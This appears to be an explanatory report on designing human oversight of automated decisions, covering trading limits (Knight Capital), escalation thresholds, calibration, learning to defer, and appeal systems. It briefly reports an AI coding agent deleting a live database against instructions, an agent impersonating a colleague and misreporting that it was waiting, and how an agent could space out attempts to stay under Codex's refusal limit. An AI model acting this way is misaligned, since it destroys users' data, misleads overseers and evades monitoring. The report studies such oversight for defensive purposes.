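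Two differences limit what a payments platform can learn from MASAI. A person read every mammogram, even those with the lowest scores, while the platform would leave most payments unread, so the trial is stronger evidence for giving risky cases a second look than for leaving safe cases unreviewed. The radiologists also didn't have to decide within seconds, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting. *ESR Essentials* describes a separate study in which radiologists took about two and a half minutes per examination with or without AI.

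### Pre-set limits and automatic halts

If a decision takes effect before anyone can read it, people have to set limits in advance, and the system blocks anything outside them or stops altogether. A limit can apply to a single decision (no card payment above $2,000), a rate (no more than 50 payments a minute to a new merchant) or a running total. A system can also compare its inputs with its outputs, and stop if it has sent more payments than it received instructions for.

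*Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the term "action envelope" for the range of actions a machine may take without approval. A named person sets the envelope, which should include only actions the organisation can undo within a tolerable time. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. The halt mechanism should also work from outside the system it stops, because a fault or an attacker may have disabled the checks inside.

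Telling an automated system not to do something does not prevent it from doing it. The same paper recounts a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Afterwards, the agent's supplier separated live data from test data and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

The sooner an automatic halt triggers, the more false alarms it causes. Suppose the invented platform's software normally blocks one payment in 100, and a faulty update makes it release everything. At 1,000 payments a minute, staff who took five minutes to notice would let 5,000 through. The platform could instead halt automatically after a long run of payments without a block. If payments were independent of each other, a run of 1,000 would occur by chance every day or two, and a run of 2,000 about once a century. Waiting for 2,000 would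 take one more minute and avoid nearly all the false halts. Real payments are less regular, so the platform would have to test the limit on its own records.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a fault that a few such limits could have contained. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

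Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally used a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg.

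When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders that resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it then had to buy.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or any automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

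Several limits were missing or had no power to stop an order:

- Knight had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- It had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block further orders.
- The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the controls on the firm's total exposure.
- A cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened.
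- Staff had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved.

Without that procedure, technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

If the unwanted positions had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in about a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds. Even a high firm-wide limit would therefore have stopped the router long before a person could have worked out what was wrong. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

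People could still have prevented the loss earlier, when the software was being installed. The SEC concluded that a second technician's check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Knight had several days to make that check, whereas nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second. An organisation that can't check each decision a machine makes can often check changes to the machine's software and settings, which are far fewer and usually less urgent.

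### Trading controls required by law

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. This rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges. They must have controls that are reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit;
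- block orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't specifically require a "kill switch", a control that stops trading immediately, but the SEC faulted Knight for not telling its technicians when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

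European Union law is more specific. The main provisions are Article 17 of MiFID II, a directive on financial markets, and Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which have applied since January 2018. Investment firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue they use. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. These rules change, so firms need to check the current text in both jurisdictions.

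The European regulation also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat its strategy. Once the algorithm reaches that limit, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Of all these controls, this one is closest to what Knight lacked. A kill switch that only cancelled unexecuted orders would have helped less, because the router kept sending new orders that were filled within moments.

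## Rules for sending a case to a person

Pre-set limits cover decisions that take effect too quickly for anyone to check. When there is time for a check but too few reviewers to check every case, an organisation needs a rule for choosing which cases to send them. A good rule compares the time reviewers would spend on a case with the harm their review is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

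The rule uses six quantities:

- p is the probability that the automated decision is wrong.
- c is the cost of a review.
- d is the catch rate.
- A is the harm done by an escaped error.
- f is the false overturn rate.
- B is the harm done by a false overturn.

If nobody reviews the case, the expected harm is pA. If someone does, the organisation pays for the review, still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, and adds some false overturns. The expected total is then c + p(1 − d)A + (1 − p)fB. A review is worthwhile when this total is below pA. Rearranging the inequality gives the rule:

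escalate when p > (c + fB) / (dA + fB)

Suppose a review on the invented payments platform costs $2, an escaped error costs $200 and a false overturn costs $50. Reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions, a higher rate than in earlier examples because doubtful cases are harder to judge. The threshold is (2 + 1) / (120 + 1), or about 2.5%. If the catch rate fell to 30%, each review would prevent half as much harm and the threshold would rise to about 4.9%.

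A payment chosen at random has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, well below either threshold. Reviewing it would prevent $0.60 of harm on average and cost about $3, including the cost of false overturns. On these figures, random checks aren't worth doing just to catch errors, but they are still useful for measuring them.

The threshold depends heavily on the amount at stake:

| Harm of an escaped error (invented example) | Threshold at a 60% catch rate | Threshold at a 30% catch rate |
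|---|---|---|
| $40 | 12% | 23% |
| $200 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| $3,000 | 0.17% | 0.33% |

Even an average payment is worth reviewing when $3,000 is at stake. If the amount is less than about $3.33, a review would cost more than it saved even if the payment were certainly wrong, so no payment that small is worth reviewing.

The two harms are reversed when the system proposes to block a payment instead of releasing it. An escaped error now blocks an honest payment, which costs $50, and a false overturn releases a fraud, which costs $200. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold rises to about 18%. A platform that used 2.5% for both kinds of decision would fill its queue with blocked payments that weren't worth reviewing.

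If more payments exceed the threshold than the staff have time to review, the platform can calculate the net benefit of each review, p(dA + fB) − (c + fB), divide it by the minutes the review takes, and send the payments with the highest values first. This has the same effect as raising c, which also rises with congestion in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

The catch rate and the false overturn rate should come from the queue that reviewers will see, since people behave differently when errors are common. The rule also accounts only for correcting errors, not for other reasons to involve a person.

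### What ranking adds to the same staff time

Suppose the invented platform ranks its payments by risk and sends reviewers the riskiest 1%, which contain half of all the errors. The 600 cases they review each hour would then include 150 wrong payments instead of 3. At a 60% catch rate, they would catch 90 an hour, compared with 1.8 under random review.

Ranking can also make shorter reviews less worthwhile. If the staff spent one minute on each payment, they could cover the riskiest 2%. Suppose this group holds 60% of the errors, or 180, and the catch rate drops to 45%. The staff would catch 81 errors, fewer than before, despite checking twice as many payments.

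| Invented example | Two-minute reviews | One-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed per hour | 600 | 1,200 |
| Errors among them | 150 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 45% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 81 |
| False overturns at 2% | 9 | About 20 |

With this ranking, the second 600 payments add only 30 errors, so one-minute reviews catch more errors only if their catch rate stays above 50%. Under random selection, it would need to stay above 30%. A better ranking increases the benefit of checking the top of the list properly.

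The same figures can show whether to hire more reviewers. Of the second 600 payments, 5% are wrong, which is above the 2.5% threshold. Additional staff spending two minutes on each payment would prevent about $3,600 of harm an hour, at a cost of $1,200 in reviews and $570 in false overturns.

### Whether a system's confidence matches its error rate

The cost rule requires a probability of error for each case, which many systems supply through a confidence score. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct.

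To check calibration, an organisation collects decisions whose correct answers it has established, groups them by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were correct. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the two, weighted by the size of each group. The average can look excellent while hiding a serious problem:

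| Invented example | Payments per hour | Average stated chance of error | Errors expected | Errors that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 600 | 25% | 150 | 150 |
| Next 1% | 600 | 5% | 30 | 30 |
| All others | 58,800 | 0.05% | 29 | 120 |

The expected calibration error is only about 0.15 percentage points, but among the payments the system rates as safest, errors are four times as common as the system estimates. These 120 errors never reach the review queue because the system assigns them high confidence, so better reviewers or longer reviews would not catch them.

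The platform can't discover this problem from its review records, since the stated probabilities are accurate for every payment its staff see. It has to check payments at all levels of confidence. A careful check of 3,000 payments from the last group would find about 6 errors on average, instead of the 1.5 that the stated probabilities imply. The platform also has to repeat the check when the system or the payments change, because fraudsters look for the cases that the system wrongly rates as safe.

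A badly calibrated system can still be useful for ranking cases. If every case has the same stakes and the staff can review a fixed number, the system only has to put the riskier cases first. When the stakes vary, the platform needs accurate probabilities to compare, for example, a 1% risk of losing $3,000 with a 10% risk of losing $40.

An organisation can correct overconfidence by replacing each stated confidence level with the error rate it has measured at that level. This correction doesn't distinguish between cases with the same stated confidence. If a system reports 99% confidence for most of its decisions and 4% of those are wrong, the cost rule at a 2.5% threshold would send all of them to a person.

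### How much review a reliability target requires

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI system's stated confidence identifies answers that need review. The study gave 16 systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. A clinician would then review every answer with confidence below a cut-off.

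The final accuracy of such an arrangement is:

share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewed answers

Chatrath and colleagues chose a cut-off for each system on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The target was 76% accuracy, and a system passed only if the lower end of its margin of error met the target. No clinician reviewed the answers. The researchers assumed that review would produce the right verdict 90% of the time.

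| System | Accuracy alone | Ranking score | Share sent for review | Estimated final accuracy | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | Only by sending everything |

The ranking score, usually called AUROC, is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well.

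None of the 16 systems scored above 0.711. The invented platform's ranking, which puts half of all errors in the riskiest 1% of cases, would score at least about 0.75, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a language model's stated confidence will rank its cases that well. Payment software trained on years of confirmed fraud might do better.

Ranking answers by stated confidence still saved reviewers work. To leave a safety margin, each cut-off had to reach an estimated 81% on the first half of the cases. If reviewers had received answers at random, they would have had to check roughly 48% of them to reach that level for either system. Ranking by confidence lowered that share by about 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 8 or 9 for GPT-5.4.

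Across the whole range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs set with the safety margin passed the second test, compared with 46% of those set without it. An organisation that picks a cut-off because it worked on last month's cases should expect a worse result next month.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. With so few values, a small change in the cut-off can add many cases to the review queue at once. Chatrath and colleagues therefore caution against comparing systems at a single target. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with the better ranking score overshot the target at its nearest usable cut-off, so it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other.

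Because clinicians were assumed to be right 90% of the time, no amount of review could raise accuracy above 90%. At a target of 85%, every system already needed people to review more than 90% of its answers. The assumed 90% may also be too high, since the answers sent to clinicians are likely to be the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 5 would still have met the 76% target if clinicians had been right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would have needed them to be right 81% of the time.

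### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

A confident error can reach a person only if something other than confidence sends it there. Several signals can do this.

**The amount at stake.** Above a certain amount, the cost rule justifies a review even at the system's average error rate. A fixed limit is easy to apply, but a fraudster who discovers a $3,000 limit can send three payments of $1,500. The limit should therefore also apply to each account's running total.

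**Novelty.** A system's past accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will handle a new kind of case, such as a payment through a newly launched service. The platform can send every such case to a person until it has enough results to judge the system's accuracy on them. If a careful check of 120 cases finds no errors, the platform can be about 95% confident that the system gets fewer than 2.5% wrong. In the invented example, reviews stop being worthwhile below that rate.

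A case can be sent to a person when two systems, built differently, reach different verdicts, since at least one of them must be wrong. This can catch errors that one system makes with high confidence, but not errors that both make. The second system has to be accurate. If it wrongly flagged even 2% of correct payments, it would send about 1,200 an hour to staff who can review only 600.

**Sudden changes in volume.** A merchant whose payments triple in an hour may be the target of a fraud in which each payment looks normal. The reviewer should get the whole surge as one case. The limit for flagging a surge should allow for ordinary fluctuations. A merchant that averages 100 independent payments an hour will exceed 130 by chance about once in 550 hours, so with a limit of 130, a platform with 10,000 such merchants would get about 18 false alarms an hour.

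**Contradictory evidence.** An AI agent on a long task may find information showing that it has made a mistake, and carry on regardless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule to call in a person after ten turns without progress would have ended the wait much sooner.

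An AI model annotated the runs in this study. All of them had failed, so the results can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions, or how many false alarms such a trigger would cause.

**The type of action.** Some actions need approval because of their type, however safe they seem to the AI system. Codex, for example, needs approval for anything it does outside its sandbox. If too many harmless actions need approval, OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow those specific actions. Allowing one testing command is safe enough, but permission to run any Python program would remove most of the protection.

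Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Claude Code, which can read files and edit those inside the project folder without approval, partly because users can undo the edits. Most other actions go to the automated reviewer.

These triggers take reviews away from the ranked list, but the loss is modest. If the invented platform reserved 60 of its 600 reviews for them by dropping the 60 lowest-ranked payments it would otherwise review, it would lose at most about 9 of its 90 catches.

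### Allowing for who will do the review

Ranking cases by the system's confidence accounts for the system's weaknesses but ignores the reviewer's. Suppose the system is 70% sure about two payments, one with a misspelled name and one from a complicated business account. Only the first is worth sending to a reviewer, because staff can resolve the misspelling with a phone call but usually misjudge the business account.

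*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train software to choose which cases to send to a person. The older approach, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s, sends a person any case in which the machine's confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) objected that this ignores how well the person will do. They trained the system that decides cases together with the one that assigns them, and included the person's mistakes in the training.

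Mozannar and Sontag (2020) put the method on a firmer mathematical footing. The ideal rule, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate it, is:

defer when the person's chance of being right ≥ the machine's chance of being right

For a choice between two options, such as releasing or blocking a payment, this is a special case of the cost rule. The machine is right with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer with probability pd + (1 − p)(1 − f). The reviewer is therefore the better choice when p > f / (d + f). The cost rule gives the same threshold if reviews are free and both kinds of error are equally harmful. With the invented platform's rates, the threshold would be about 3.2%. Learning to defer has the advantage of estimating the reviewer's accuracy separately for each case instead of using one average.

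Software can't compare these probabilities directly, because it doesn't know them. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers, and the model divides 100% among all of them. During training, the model pays this penalty on each case:

penalty = −log(share given to the correct answer) − log(share given to "defer")

The second part counts only if the person got that case right. Suppose the right answer for some kind of payment is "release" 70% of the time and "block" 30% of the time, and staff are right 80% of the time. The average penalty is lowest when the shares for "release", "block" and "defer" are in the proportions 70 : 30 : 80, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the payment goes to a person, as the ideal rule requires.

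In this basic form, a reviewer who was always better than the machine would receive every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DeCCaF that limits each person's workload. One model estimates the chance that a payment or application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge it correctly. A third program assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping each person within their limit.

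DeCCaF also accounts for some errors being more serious than others, and it can be trained on ordinary records in which only one person reviewed each case. Earlier methods for teams generally required every reviewer to have judged every training case, which few organisations could arrange.

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested the method on applications to open bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. The applications were artificial but based on real ones, and the nine fraud analysts were simulated. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. In one typical scenario, the cost per 100 applications, measured in missed frauds, was:

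| How the system assigned cases | Cost per 100 applications |
|---|---|
| The software decided every case | 4.58 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF wasn't clearly better than random assignment in one of the six scenarios. The test gave the software and each analyst about a tenth of the cases, so it mainly shows the value of matching cases to people and provides little evidence about how many cases people should review. The best analysts may also receive the hardest cases and then look worse in their performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone random cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

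Work from 2026 accounts for changes in a reviewer's accuracy during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* trains the assignment rule on simulated people who make mistakes because of fatigue. Mou and colleagues instead estimate a reviewer's current reliability from that person's recent right and wrong answers. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose accuracy on healthy patients fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

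In experiments with images, chest X-rays and hate speech, the method outperformed one that ignored the time of day. The reviewers were again simulated, although some mimicked the declining accuracy of real people. The method also depends on finding out quickly whether the reviewer was right. A payments platform may learn this only weeks later, when a customer reports fraud, so it would have to rely on seeded errors or a rapid second check.

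Under the cost rule, a tired reviewer gets fewer cases, because the threshold for sending a case rises as the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors. But the cases the reviewer no longer sees still contain errors, so a break or a replacement may prevent more harm than a better way of assigning cases.

### When nobody answers

Every rule for sending a case to a person needs a second rule for when nobody responds. The second rule should set a time limit, name someone else to try, and specify what the system does if that person doesn't answer either.

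The time limit depends on how long the decision can wait. Suppose a platform can hold a transfer for ten minutes and a review takes two, so a reviewer has to start within eight minutes. If reaching a second reviewer can take three minutes, the platform has to contact that person within five. The second reviewer should come from another team or shift, because a crowded queue usually delays everyone who works on it.

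The default should be whichever outcome does less expected harm. If H is the harm of holding a correct payment, the platform should keep holding when

p > H / (A + H)

If no reviewer is available and delaying a correct payment does $50 of harm (H), the platform should hold a $200 payment only when it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. For a $3,000 payment, the threshold is 1.6%. A $200 payment with a 10% risk deserves a review, but the platform should release it if nobody is available to review it. H grows with time, since delaying someone's wages for a day does more damage than delaying them for ten minutes, so the platform may need to change its default as the delay gets longer.

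The system should record an unanswered request separately from a refusal. OpenAI does this in Codex, which tells the AI agent that a timeout by itself doesn't prove an action is unsafe. The distinction also helps managers, because many refusals suggest the system is making bad decisions, while many timeouts suggest it is sending more cases than the staff can handle.

If timeouts continue, the organisation can narrow what the system is allowed to do. The invented platform might apply these steps to first transfers to a new payee:

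| Situation (invented example) | Response |
|---|---|
| Nobody has opened the case after 5 minutes | Send it to a second reviewer on call |
| Nobody has reviewed it after 10 minutes | Apply the default for its risk and amount, and tell the customer about any delay |
| More than 5% of cases reach the default within 30 minutes | Stop offering immediate transfers above $1,000 and schedule them for the next day |
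| More than 20% do so | Stop immediate first transfers altogether until the queue clears |

Scheduling transfers for the next day gives staff more time to decide. Raising the risk threshold would also shorten the queue, but only by letting more errors through unchecked. A named person should decide when to restore the wider scope; otherwise, the system could switch back and forth as the queue rises and falls.

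The fallback can be weak if the system was trained on the assumption that reviewers would be available. Some learning-to-defer methods train a system to specialise in the cases it will keep, at the expense of those it will probably pass to reviewers. Alves and colleagues advise against this in practice, because the system would perform worst on the cases it had to decide when reviewers were away.

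There may also be a legal reason to prepare to narrow or withdraw a system's powers. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that a responsible director could not authorise an AI agent without measures that limit its authority and let people revoke it. They are advocating their own legal and technical framework, and courts have yet to settle many of the questions involved.

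### Handing control back after repeated refusals

When an automated reviewer refuses an action, it usually makes sense to let the AI agent try something safer before interrupting a person. But an agent that keeps getting refused may have misunderstood its task, or an attacker may be directing it. Claude Code and Codex both count refusals for this reason. The table gives their limits as documented in the first half of 2026, though the companies may have changed them since.

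| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Total refusals | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of the same turn |
| What happens next | The agent stops and the user decides | Codex interrupts the turn and displays a warning |

In Codex, any outcome other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals. If an automated reviewer wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, a Claude Code session will reach the limit of 20 total refusals after about 5,000 reviewed actions, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Codex avoids this by counting only recent refusals, but an agent that spread out its attempts could receive 9 refusals in every 50 reviews without triggering the limit.

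Claude Code can also run without a user present. Anthropic then has it end the process when it reaches a limit, since there is nobody to ask. Stopping is a reasonable default for most programming work but is less safe halfway through a change to a live database, so an organisation should keep such changes out of unattended sessions or make sure it can reverse them.

A person who disagrees with a refusal needs a way to overrule it without turning off automated review. In Codex, the user can select a refused action and approve one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the automated reviewer checks it again, taking the approval into account. The reviewer can still refuse if company policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

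Other organisations can use the same idea, but they have to base the numbers on how often refusals normally occur. On the invented platform's ranked queue, reviewers would overturn about 16.5% of decisions (15% correctly and 1.5% wrongly). Three overturns in a row would happen by chance about twice an hour, but six in a row would happen only about once every four days, so six is a much better reason to suspend automatic decisions and call an engineer.

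## Letting those affected call for a check

The escalation rules above use software or a fixed limit to select which cases a human reviewer sees. A challenge instead lets someone affected by a decision choose to have it reviewed. If the invented platform blocks a customer's payment, she knows whether she meant to send it, while the software can only estimate this from her past behaviour.

Suppose the platform blocks 600 payments an hour, of which 60 are honest. If half of the honest customers challenge the block, along with 5% of the other blocked customers, the staff receive 57 challenges, of which 30 are justified. Errors make up about 53% of these cases, compared with 25% of the ranked queue and 0.5% of payments chosen at random. At a 60% catch rate, the staff would correct 18 errors in 114 minutes, or about 9.5 per hour of work, against 4.5 for the ranked queue.

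But the platform makes 300 errors an hour, and in this example the other 240 are bad payments that it released. The fraudsters who made those payments won't ask for a review.

### How baseball's challenge system works

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by without swinging, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. A strike counts against the batter, and a ball counts in the batter's favour. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, introduced the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS), which tracks the pitch. The umpire still makes the call first, and ABS can check and correct it on request.

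Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) sets out the rules. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. The batter, catcher or pitcher has about two seconds to decide, without consulting anyone, and the answer arrives within about 15 seconds. When the Milwaukee Brewers tried taping a green card to the dugout rail in spring training to show players that it was a good time to challenge, MLB stopped them.

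Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 a game, according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster. ABS overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Sports Illustrated's *Four Things We Learned From Spring Training ABS Challenge Data* (2026) attributes the catchers' success to their view of the plate. The rates aren't fully comparable, because batters dispute strikes while catchers and pitchers dispute balls.

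If a game has about 300 pitches and batters let half of them go by, umpires would call about 150 pitches a game, or 365,000 over the 2,430-game season. Players would challenge about 2.9% of those calls. That is about 1.5% of all pitches, including those batters swing at, which is close to the 1.4% that Sports Illustrated reported for spring training.

### Why 54% is not the umpires' error rate

Players challenge calls that they believe are wrong, so errors are far more common among challenged calls than among the rest. The 5,686 overturned calls are about 1.6% of the estimated 365,000 calls. If ABS measures pitches correctly, the umpires' true error rate is at least that high, and any wrong calls that nobody challenged would raise it further.

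The share of challenged decisions that a check reverses is the *reversal rate*. If every check reaches the right answer:

reversal rate = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × g)

Here e is the share of all decisions that are wrong, w is the share of wrong decisions that someone challenges, and g is the share of correct decisions that someone challenges. Very different error rates can produce the same reversal rate, depending on how many errors people challenge. Each of the three rows below would produce baseball's 54% reversal rate.

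| Assumed error rate | Wrong calls in the season | Wrong calls that players challenged | Correct calls that players challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,300 | 78% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 21,900 | 26% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 36,500 | 16% | 1.5% |

Challenges succeed less often as a game goes on, which shows how much the success rate depends on the players. KSL reports that players won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings but 40% in the ninth, which is usually the last. Umpires are unlikely to have become that much more accurate by then; players had become more willing to challenge when they were unsure.

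Reversal rates are a poor way to rank individual umpires for the same reason. *The MLB umpires getting the most exposed by ABS*, a 2026 FanSided article, put Andy Fletcher at the top of its list after the first month, with 18 of his 21 challenged calls (85.7%) overturned. Most umpires had seen between 1,100 and 1,600 pitches by then. By the end of the season, his rate had fallen to 66.1% of 121 challenges. That was still the highest rate among umpires with more than 100 challenges, but the early ranking had exaggerated the difference because it was based on so few calls.

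### When a challenge is worth making

A player who challenges gains something if the call was wrong and costs the team a challenge if it was right. Let p be the chance that the challenge succeeds, G the gain from correcting the call, and V the value of the challenge that the team would lose. The player should challenge when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

p × G > (1 − p) × V

which rearranges to

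p > V / (G + V)

V is how much more the team can expect to gain over the rest of the game with its present number of challenges than with one fewer. It is usually larger for the last challenge than for the first of two, and it shrinks as the game nears its end.

Suppose a team loses 0.2 runs on average when a challenge fails. If correcting the call is worth 0.3 runs, the player needs a chance of success above 40%. If it is worth only 0.05 runs, the player needs a chance above 80%. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players much the same rule: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have." On the last pitch of a game, the team has no later use for its challenge, so any chance of success justifies using it.

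The inning figures fit this rule. Players made more challenges in the ninth inning than in any other (1,366, compared with an average of 1,005 in each of the first three), even though many games end halfway through it. Players who challenge sensibly would have a lower success rate in that inning.

A very high success rate can even mean that someone challenges too seldom. A player who challenges only when certain leaves many probable errors uncorrected. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without challenging once. Teams increased their challenges from 3.76 a game in March to 4.61 in September. Their accuracy seems to have dropped little, judging by the 55.2% success rate that the Associated Press' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best* (2026) gives for the first full week. In the playoffs, teams challenged more often still and batters won a larger share,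 according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

The limit on challenges also has a drawback, because a team that has been wrong twice can't correct any later error, however obvious. Washington's Jorbit Vivas found this out when he asked for a check after his team had used up both challenges.

A payments platform could use the same rule for merchants, who send payments every day and would miss a lost challenge. The rule would work badly for a customer whose payments are blocked once in five years. She would rarely need another challenge, so the limit wouldn't make her more selective, and one failed challenge could leave her without help the next time she needed it.

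### Appeals against automated removal

Social media platforms work the other way round, since software usually makes the first decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users complain to the platform for free. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute settlement body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed against 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

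Since July 2025, platforms have had to report in a common format. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest services' reports for the second half of 2025. The services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions in 17.7 million of them (39.1%). The figures differ widely between some services.

| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed in full or in part |
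|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The baseball figures are a reason not to read the reversal rate as an error rate, though Maynard calls it the closest thing in the DSA data to a self-graded one. On its own, YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are good, that it is reluctant to reverse them, or that its users send many hopeless complaints.

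The two measures can differ widely, as TikTok's own figures show. In the same half-year, it removed about 112 million items in the EU, and automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, Social Media Today reported. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", yet it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints. Both figures could be true if people mostly appeal against the bad decisions.

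An error rate of 2.4% on some 105 million automated removals would mean about 2.5 million errors, but TikTok reversed its decisions in about 7.1 million complaints, so the figures must count different things. Complaints can concern suspended accounts or reports that TikTok rejected, as well as removed posts, and a partial reversal counts as a reversal. TikTok may also restore some posts that would count as correctly removed under its stricter accuracy check.

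TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide between April and June 2026, 97.4% of them automatically, and reinstated about 6.3 million after appeals, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. The reinstated videos equal about 3.3% of removals, though some of them were probably removed in the previous quarter. The figure also excludes wrongly removed videos whose makers didn't appeal.

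### How definitions change the reversal rate

The common format standardises the reports more than what they count, and services still differ in what they treat as a complaint. If Google Search's 17.8 million complaints had all failed, including them would lower Maynard's overall rate from 39.1% to 28%.

Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows the same problem on a small scale. Automattic, the company behind Tumblr, received 153 appeals from people who had reported content. It approved 1, changing the earlier decision, and rejected 8, leaving the decision in place. It classed the other 144 as invalid because they didn't contest a past report. The reversal rate is 11% without the invalid appeals and 0.7% with them.

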